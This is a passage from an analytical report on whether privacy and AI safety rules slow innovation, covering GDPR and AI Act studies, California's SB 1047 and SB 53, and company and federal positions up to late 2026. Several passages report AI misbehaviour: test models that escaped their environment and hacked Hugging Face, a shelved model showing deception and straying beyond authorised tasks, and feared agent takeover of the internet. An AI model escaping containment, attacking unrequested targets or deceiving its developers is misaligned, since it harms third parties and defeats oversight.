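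Investors also reacted to the GDPR. Jin, Leccese and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?*, studied venture capital deals from 2014 to 2019. They extended a method called difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a group affected by a rule with the change in an unaffected group. Their triple-difference version makes two such comparisons and subtracts one from the other:

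$$(\Delta E_{\text{data}}-\Delta E_{\text{other}})-(\Delta U_{\text{data}}-\Delta U_{\text{other}})$$

Here Δ is the change after the GDPR, *E* is Europe, *U* is the United States, and "data" marks the industries most exposed to privacy law. Subtracting the other industries removes the effects of anything that influenced all European business, such as a weak economy. Subtracting the American figures removes the effects of anything that influenced data-heavy industries on both continents.

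By this measure, funding rounds with American investors and no EU investors fell by 19.2% in the exposed European industries. Some Americans may have started to invest alongside Europeans instead, so total funding didn't necessarily fall by as much. The summary of an earlier version, NBER's *Privacy Regulation and Transatlantic Venture Investment* (2025), reports that the share of European deals with both American and EU investors rose by 37 percentage points. EU investors' own deals didn't fall significantly. American investment in the EU still dropped by an estimated $1.6 billion a year, although the pullback eased over time.

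The method also assumes that, without the GDPR, the gap between data-heavy and other industries would have changed by the same amount in Europe and the United States. A boom limited to American data companies would make it look as if the GDPR had harmed European ones.

After the GDPR took effect, American investors became less likely to lead a round or invest alone, and lead investors ended up closer to the companies they backed. This suggests that part of the problem was the difficulty of judging a start-up under an unfamiliar foreign law. Of the GDPR findings, this one probably carries over best to AI rules, because investors could have the same difficulty with the AI Act. The size of the effect may not carry over, since the GDPR restricts the use of personal data, which data companies sell or depend on.

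### Early evidence on the AI Act

The AI Act's high-risk duties have been delayed, so researchers can only measure how people reacted to the prospect of them. The European Commission's research centre has acknowledged that "only implementation" can show how the burden falls on firms of different sizes. *Reading Between the Lines*, a commentary by the law firm King & Spalding, quotes this and calls the Act "legislating by hypothesis", though that description fits almost any new law.

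*Jurisdictional Capital and AI Regulation* (2026), an event study published by the International Monetary Fund, measures how far share prices moved beyond what the wider market would predict when the European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. It reports higher returns for firms that combined a deeper presence in the EU with faster hiring of AI staff. The effect was stronger for high-risk AI and for firms with earlier experience of compliance. The researchers conclude that investors value experience with EU rules because it helps a firm cope with new ones.

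These firms gained relative to others, which could happen even if the proposal lowered the value of the group as a whole. Investors may also have expected the Act to keep out less experienced rivals, so the higher returns could reflect weaker competition rather than more innovation. The study leaves out start-ups, the companies critics worry about most, because they have no share price. It provides direct evidence about who benefits from an AI law, but not about whether the law slows innovation.

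Graham and Nur Akcan (2026), in *Diagnosing the impact of the EU AI Act on market access*, studied healthcare, where AI devices already need approval. They compared approvals, new patent filings and venture funding before and after the Act's announcement, covering six years in total. They found no sustained, statistically significant change, except for a difference between the EU and non-EU averages in OECD data. This counts against the prediction that the prospect of the Act alone would empty the market. But medical device makers are used to regulators, and the Act might add much more paperwork for a company selling hiring software than for them.

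In *Does EU Regulation Stifle Innovation?*, Tomić and Dragičević (2026) compared patenting in the EU with that in the United States and other countries, using 4.7 million applications to the European Patent Office from across the whole economy. They found no absolute fall in EU patenting after the GDPR, the European Green Deal or the AI Act, and in AI the EU did better than the United States. They also estimated that the strictness of regulation explains only about 2% of the gap in research spending between the EU and the United States.

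The fact that patents did not fall is weak evidence that the rules didn't slow innovation, because patenting might have risen faster without them. The EU also spent heavily on the technologies it was regulating, including a €43 billion programme for computer chips alongside the AI Act, so subsidies may explain a good record in AI patents. The 2% figure depends on how well researchers can score the strictness of a country's laws. Aghion and colleagues avoided such scores because the scores tend to correlate with other national differences that are hard to control for.

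The GDPR's effect is the easiest of the three to isolate, because the EU offered no matching subsidies for privacy technology. The number of European patents fell relative to other countries, but the number of high-quality patents rose. This resembles the French result, in which firms gave up small improvements but kept producing important ones. It suggests that simply counting patents could exaggerate how much AI safety rules harm innovation.

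The most negative finding on the AI Act comes from a Politecnico di Milano thesis, which deserves less weight than the published research. The thesis applies difference-in-differences to more than 55,000 AI start-ups founded between 2005 and 2023, comparing the EU with the United States before and after the Act was proposed in April 2021. After the proposal, the EU produced significantly fewer new AI start-ups relative to the United States.

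The American boom in generative AI could explain much of this. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, during the period studied, and investors put large sums into companies near the leading developers. AI companies now receive nearly half of the world's venture capital, according to the European Commission's *Funding the AI Economy* (2025). If the EU and the United States each started 100 AI companies per year before the proposal, and the EU started 120 and the United States 150 per year afterwards, the method would show a loss of 30 European companies per year even though Europe was starting more than before.

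Further checks that included the rest of the world gave a similar result, which makes a purely American explanation less likely. It would be more informative to check whether the gap opened in 2021, before the boom, or only in 2023. It would also help to compare AI start-ups with other European software start-ups, which faced the same investors and economy but not the AI Act.

### What managers and developers report

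Cuéllar, Larsen and colleagues (2022) ran an experiment on more than a thousand American managers, reported in *Does Information About AI Regulation Change Manager Evaluation of Ethical Concerns*. Some managers read about a proposed general law, the Algorithmic Accountability Act, which would require large firms to assess their own AI systems. Others read about privacy law, the regulator for their industry, or existing law that already covers AI, and a control group read none of this. The managers were assigned to these groups at random, so differences between the groups should come from the information.

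Managers who read about the general law planned to use AI in about 16% fewer business processes, or about half a process per firm, based on the whole-sample average of 3.4. All four kinds of information lowered managers' intention to adopt AI and raised the importance they gave to safety. Brookings' *How does information about AI regulation affect managers' choices?*, a summary by the same researchers, adds that this trade-off was sharper in small firms and did not appear in the car and transport industry. Managers also moved two or three percentage points of their AI budget into strategy, mostly from staff training and bought-in software.

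The managers stated these intentions minutes after reading about legal risk, and nobody checked what they did later. Even a reminder of laws already in force made them less willing to adopt AI, so part of the effect may come simply from thinking about lawyers, and it could fade. Most of the managers would be buying AI, not building it. The experiment is therefore good evidence that news of regulation can slow the spread of AI among cautious firms, but much weaker evidence that it would make developers invent less.

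The App Association's *EU & U.K. 2025 Small Tech Business AI Survey Findings* (2025) reports on a survey of 557 small technology firms in the EU and Britain in August and September 2025. Of the developers who responded, 35% said they had removed or downgraded features to comply with EU rules. The App Association is a trade group that lobbies for lighter regulation. More than half of its sponsorship revenue in 2020 came from Apple, according to Gizmodo's *Apple’s Quietly Funding an ‘Astroturf Lobbying Group’ Claiming to Represent App Developers*.

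About half the firms in the sample develop AI, so the 35% is roughly a hundred companies. They were answering about EU rules in general, at a time when the AI Act's high-risk duties did not apply. Most of the changes involved data handling or safety checks. The survey also didn't establish whether the features were any good. If a company drops a feature because it leaks customers' data, the company loses something it could sell, but its customers may be better off.

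A trade group found that nearly 60% of European developers and 44% of small American firms said regulation had delayed their products, according to *Europe's AI rules slow tech startups while US speeds ahead, report finds* (Jones, 2025), published by Semafor. The United States has no general AI law, so a good part of the European figure must reflect complaints small firms make under any legal system. The difference of about 15 percentage points is a better guide to what Europe's stricter rules might add.

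Surprisingly, 61% of the same European firms expected regulation to speed up AI adoption by creating clarity and trust, while 16% expected it to slow adoption. And 59% thought additional rules would strengthen innovation, while 15% thought they would weaken it. The sponsor's bias is unlikely to explain these answers, since they weaken its case. But they are forecasts, whereas the firms say features have already been removed.

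### Trust, use and public opinion

Regulation can raise demand by building trust only if people trust regulated AI more and therefore use it more. A survey can measure whether people say they would trust it. Testing whether they would use it more requires offering the same service with and without a credible safety certificate and counting the customers for each. The 61% of firms that expect trust to speed adoption were predicting this effect on use.

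Data on actual use so far give little support to the prediction that customers are mainly waiting for legal protection before they adopt AI. About half of the small European firms surveyed actively used AI in 2025, compared with nearly two-thirds of the American ones, according to The App Association. But the European firms also reported getting new AI tools later than companies elsewhere, which may partly explain the gap, and the AI Act can hardly have built much trust before its main duties applied.

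*AI in Business*, a master's thesis (Ion, 2025), finds a much larger gap, with business adoption 35 percentage points lower in France, under the EU's AI Act, than in Britain. The comparison covers only two countries and about a year of the Act, so it can't separate the law's effect from anything else that changed in France or Britain. Few of the Act's duties applied during that time, so an effect that large is not credible.

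Differences in management could help explain such gaps. Silicon Continent's *What explains heterogeneity in AI adoption?* describes research that found a correlation of 0.81 between countries' scores for management quality and their use of AI. Within Britain, 20% of the best-managed tenth of firms used AI, compared with 2% of the worst-managed tenth. Good managers may also work in richer firms with better computers, so management may not explain the whole difference. But these firms all face the same national law, so adoption can vary widely for reasons other than regulation.

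People may want strict rules whether or not the rules would lead them to use more technology. ECIPE (2025), a Brussels think tank, reported on an Ipsos survey of 3,500 consumers in seven central and eastern European countries. About 55% favoured strong rules for digital platforms even if new features arrived more slowly, while 39% said that once-simple tasks now took more steps. People can support a rule and still find it annoying, though ECIPE calls this a paradox.

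The question was about platforms such as social networks, where getting a feature late is a small loss. People might answer differently if testing an AI model for dangerous abilities meant getting a new medical treatment a year later. The question also assumed that rules would cause a delay, so the 55% who wanted them were judging whether safety is worth the delay, not whether rules slow innovation.

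## What happened when American states and AI companies adopted safety rules

California has come closest to testing how an AI safety law affects developers. In August 2024 its legislature passed a strict bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed on 29 September. Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, a milder law that took effect in January 2026. Newsom said 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in the state, so a badly designed law there could do a lot of damage.

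### What SB 1047 would have required

The California Legislature's bill, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, applied only to very large models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of more than $100 million. Its computing threshold was ten times the one for the heaviest duties in the EU's AI Act.

Before training such a model, a developer would have had to write a plan for preventing critical harm, publish how it would test for that harm, and make sure it could shut the model down. Critical harm meant mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, according to the legal blog Inside Global Tech. The developer would also have had to report safety incidents within 72 hours and pay for outside audits, though it could have ignored the auditors' recommendations.

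Two provisions of the California Legislature's *SB 1047* went well beyond paperwork. One banned the release of a model if there was an "unreasonable risk" that it would cause or materially enable critical harm. Anthropic (2024), in a letter to Newsom, read the other as clarifying liability law so that a developer might share responsibility for foreseeable harm that other people did with its model. How much responsibility would depend partly on the quality of the developer's safety plan. Fines could reach 10% of the computing cost of training for a first violation and 30% for later ones, the law firm Pillsbury noted. For a model that just met the cost threshold, those maximums would be $10 million and $30 million.

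### What opponents predicted

OpenAI predicted in August 2024 that California's AI bill would slow innovation and lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state. Meta said the bill would make the state unfavourable to AI development, and Google also raised concerns, according to a Reuters story in ThePrint. NDTV's *OpenAI says California's controversial AI bill will hurt innovation* reported that start-ups and venture capitalists called the bill an overreach for a technology still in its early stages.

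Supporters answered that SB 1047 would place few or no new duties on most AI start-ups and on all companies that build applications on other firms' models (*What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*). State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, replied that OpenAI's letter "doesn't criticise a single provision" of it (Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024)).

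The bill's supporters were right about direct costs. A start-up that spends $5 million on training is far below the bill's $100 million threshold, so it would have escaped the fixed compliance costs that are hardest on small firms. Start-ups had a better case against the bill's indirect effects. Many of them build on open-weight models that large companies publish, and if the bill had persuaded Meta to stop publishing its largest models, those start-ups would have lost them.

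A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot recall the copies or control what other people train them to do. Critics therefore feared that the bill's shutdown requirement would make open release impossible. In the final bill, the requirement covered only models that a company directly controls, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). Supporters also said that a developer could still publish any model after testing it and reasonably judging the risk acceptable.

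The bill would have kept the original developer responsible for modified copies of its model unless someone else used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, costing more than $10 million, to train them further. Removing a model's safety training costs far less than that. If a little extra training could turn a model into a useful guide to making weapons, the bill might well have ruled out publishing the model.

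Critics see that as a serious loss for research and competition, while supporters can reply that nobody can withdraw such a model once it is public. How much open release the bill would have prevented depends on how many models are dangerous in this way, and in 2024 there were probably few or none. Anthropic's *The case for targeted regulation*, published that October, described the extra help a frontier model gave with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons as "relatively small" but growing rapidly.

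### The veto and the law that followed

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) argued that the bill could create a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might turn out to be as dangerous as the large ones it covered. He also objected that it ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. Cost was not his main objection. He rejected waiting for a catastrophe before acting, and he was willing to have California act alone.

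His first objection conflicts with the opponents' case. If small models can be just as dangerous, the obvious remedy is to regulate more developers, including start-ups with little money for compliance. The law he signed a year later uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations and also takes no account of the setting. The main difference was in what companies have to do, so the burden on them may have mattered more to him than his message suggests.

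On the day of the veto Newsom also enlisted outside experts, who became the Joint California Policy Working Group. They recommended an approach they called "trust but verify". Companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, and the government gets ways to check. Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, start from much the same dilemma as Collingridge and conclude that the first law should mainly produce evidence for later ones. (One of the writers, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, has since joined Anthropic, and an adviser, Dean Ball, has joined OpenAI.)

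Senator Scott Wiener rebuilt SB 53 on the group's advice in July 2025, according to his *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. Legislators then dropped independent audits that would have started in 2030 and raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million, according to a California Assembly analysis. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reported that the bill was weaker after the technology industry lobbied.

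| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (in force since January 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train | Over 10²⁶ operations |
| Developers | Anyone training such a model | Heaviest duties only above $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Safety plan | Required | Required |
| Release of dangerous models | Banned if the risk is unreasonable | No ban |
| Outside audits | Required | Not required |
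| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days |
| Maximum fine | 10% of training compute cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation |
| Liability for harm | Clarified, and tied to the safety plan | Nothing new |

McGuireWoods' *California’s First-in-the-Nation Frontier AI Law Sets Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025) gives the thresholds for SB 53, and Baker Botts' *California's New Regulations for Developers of Frontier AI Models* gives the fine. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the maximum fine for one violation is $1 million, or 0.2% of that revenue.

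### What SB 53 has cost so far

SB 53 probably places little extra burden on the companies it covers, though the evidence is indirect. When Anthropic (2025) endorsed the bill, it said the duties would formalise what it and many other frontier developers already did, and it named Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft as having similar practices. The burden would grow if a company wanted to stop those practices.

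If complying with the law required ten extra staff at $400,000 each, the $4 million cost would be 0.8% of revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold and 0.01% for one with revenue of $40 billion.

AI development did not visibly stall either. Ziosi and colleagues describe striking advances in mathematics and coding in the year after SB 53 passed. But this doesn't show whether the predictions about SB 1047 were right, because SB 53 left out that bill's release ban, audits and liability provisions.

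In July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). OpenAI disclosed it anyway. The law's low cost is therefore partly a result of its narrow coverage.

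### Was it regulatory capture?

Since 2023, Andrew Ng, who co-founded the research group Google Brain, and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, had been accusing leading AI companies of exaggerating the dangers of AI to win rules that would hold back open-weight competitors.

SB 1047 is a poor example of this. Google, Meta and OpenAI would have borne much of the cost, and all three objected to the bill. The US Chamber of Commerce asked for a veto. Elon Musk, who founded xAI, supported the bill, but Anthropic said only that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs" and that it was not certain of this. Meta, LeCun's employer, also had an interest because it published open-weight models.

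The history of SB 53 fits the charge even less well in one respect, because legislators raised the revenue threshold fivefold, and a large company that wanted to burden its smaller rivals would have tried to lower it. But capture can also mean that companies weaken the rules meant to restrain them, and the loss of the audits after industry lobbying looks much more like that.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic changed their positions

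In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a US Senate committee that the government should consider licensing the most capable models. Fifteen months later OpenAI opposed SB 1047, which contained nothing as strict as a licence, saying that such rules should be federal. OpenAI (2025), in *OpenAI's letter to Governor Newsom on harmonized regulation*, warned that a patchwork of state rules "could slow innovation without improving safety".

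The Hugging Face break-in led OpenAI to change its position again. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reported that in August 2026 the company asked the state to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation. Developers would have to watch for serious incidents, which OpenAI defined narrowly as conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. OpenAI has preferred federal rules throughout, but it no longer treats a state law as mainly a threat to innovation.

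Anthropic's position has changed more steadily, towards stricter rules each time. In October 2024 it wanted companies to publish their safety policies and test results, with some incentive to make the policies effective. It conceded that no regulation would impose "literally zero burden", but thought safety requirements could even speed up progress. As evidence, it said its own safety research had often helped AI science in general, but it gave no figures.

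By 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thought transparency was no longer enough. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he proposed rules modeled on aviation regulation. Independent testers would examine the largest models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. The government could block a model that failed. He did not want stricter rules everywhere, and in medicine he worried more that regulators would be too slow to approve drugs that AI helps discover.

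In September 2026 Amodei, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further and called for companies to slow the pace at which they make models more capable. He gave two reasons. AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and the agents behind the Hugging Face incident had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of such agents could take over much of the internet. His plan has three steps:

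1. Developers give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Anthropic committed to this on its own.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes coordination difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. He argues that an extra year or two now could make a large difference to safety. He openly accepts a trade-off that many defenders of regulation deny. He wants less of one kind of innovation for a while so that research on controlling AI, which is largely a social innovation, can catch up.

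The charge of regulatory capture is stronger here than it was against SB 1047. Amodei writes that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage", but an agreement among today's leaders to slow down together could also protect them from newcomers. His testing proposal sets its threshold by computing power alone, so it could cover a well-funded start-up with no revenue. Such a start-up would be exempt from the heaviest duties of SB 53. In 2025, when Amodei opposed a ban on state AI laws, Reason's *This AI Company Wants Washington To Keep Its Competitors Off the Market* had already argued that his rules would reduce competition. The evaluators inside Anthropic count against the charge, because they burden the company without restricting anyone else.

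David Sacks, who chairs President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, called the idea that AI will make humanity extinct a "hoax". According to White's *AI safeguards debate marches on for US policymakers, AI developers*, he said that existing rules already hold AI companies responsible for harmful tools and that any new federal law must make sense. Calling extinction a hoax doesn't answer Amodei's essay, because Amodei's near-term fear is a takeover of computers that might do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The point about existing rules is more relevant, but a company can pay compensation only up to what it owns. Sacks has a stronger case when he asks for rules that make sense, since Amodei's timetable is a forecast and Amodei has not shown how much a year's delay would improve safety.

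### Colorado, Congress and the White House

In 2024, Colorado passed a broader law than California's SB 53. It aimed to prevent discrimination by AI systems that help make important decisions, such as whom to hire or lend to, so it is more like the EU's high-risk duties than SB 53. It was due to apply in February 2026, but legislators postponed it to June 2026 and have also narrowed it. Even if it had taken effect in June, it would have had only about five months to have any effect by December 2026. As with the EU's delay, these changes provide little evidence of the law's actual costs.

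Federal efforts to preempt state AI laws became serious in 2025, when Republicans in Congress proposed a 10-year moratorium on them. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a budget bill. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot override a state law by itself. In September 2026, Senators Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that might require government approval before companies launch certain models, according to White. Two months later, Ziosi and colleagues still described the federal government as grappling with how to regulate frontier AI. It is unclear how much preemption would save, because the roughly 1,000 state rules OpenAI counted in 2025 were only bills, and the frontier laws passed by New York and Illinois are similar to California's.

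For now the federal government relies on voluntary promises. Several AI companies signed the White House Accord in September 2026, and in December the administration announced deadlines for SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. Reuters reported in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that they agreed to form an internal safety team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Still, an administration that campaigns against overregulation has got companies to promise outside audits three years before California's abandoned requirement would have begun. If the companies keep that promise, they must have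 thought they could afford the audits, at least on terms they could help set.

### When safety standards delay a product

Safety standards can delay a model. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it after it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The model showed more deception and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks, according to Reuters (2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI says its stricter requirements are slowing its releases. The company released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November, so customers waited only weeks for a new flagship.

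AI improved faster than usual over the same period. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief - November 11, 2026*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on an index that combines many benchmarks, five points above the previous record and ahead of the earlier trend. Epoch had put the normal pace at about 14 points a year, so a five-point gain would normally take roughly four months.

Neither fact measures the effect of a law. OpenAI shelved the model under its own standards, so a law with the same standards would not have delayed the model further, though it might have delayed a less careful competitor. OpenAI may also have tightened its standards partly because it expected new laws after the Hugging Face incident, in which case regulation would have caused some of the delay.

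The rapid progress is just as hard to interpret. It happened while SB 53 was in force, but AI had also begun to do more of the work of developing new models, which could hide a small slowdown caused by the law. A difference-in-differences study would need similar developers that the law doesn't cover, but SB 53 began to apply to all the leading American developers on the same day. Researchers could compare how long companies take to release models trained with just over and just under 10²⁶ operations, before and after January 2026, but so few companies train models of that size that one shelved release could change the result.
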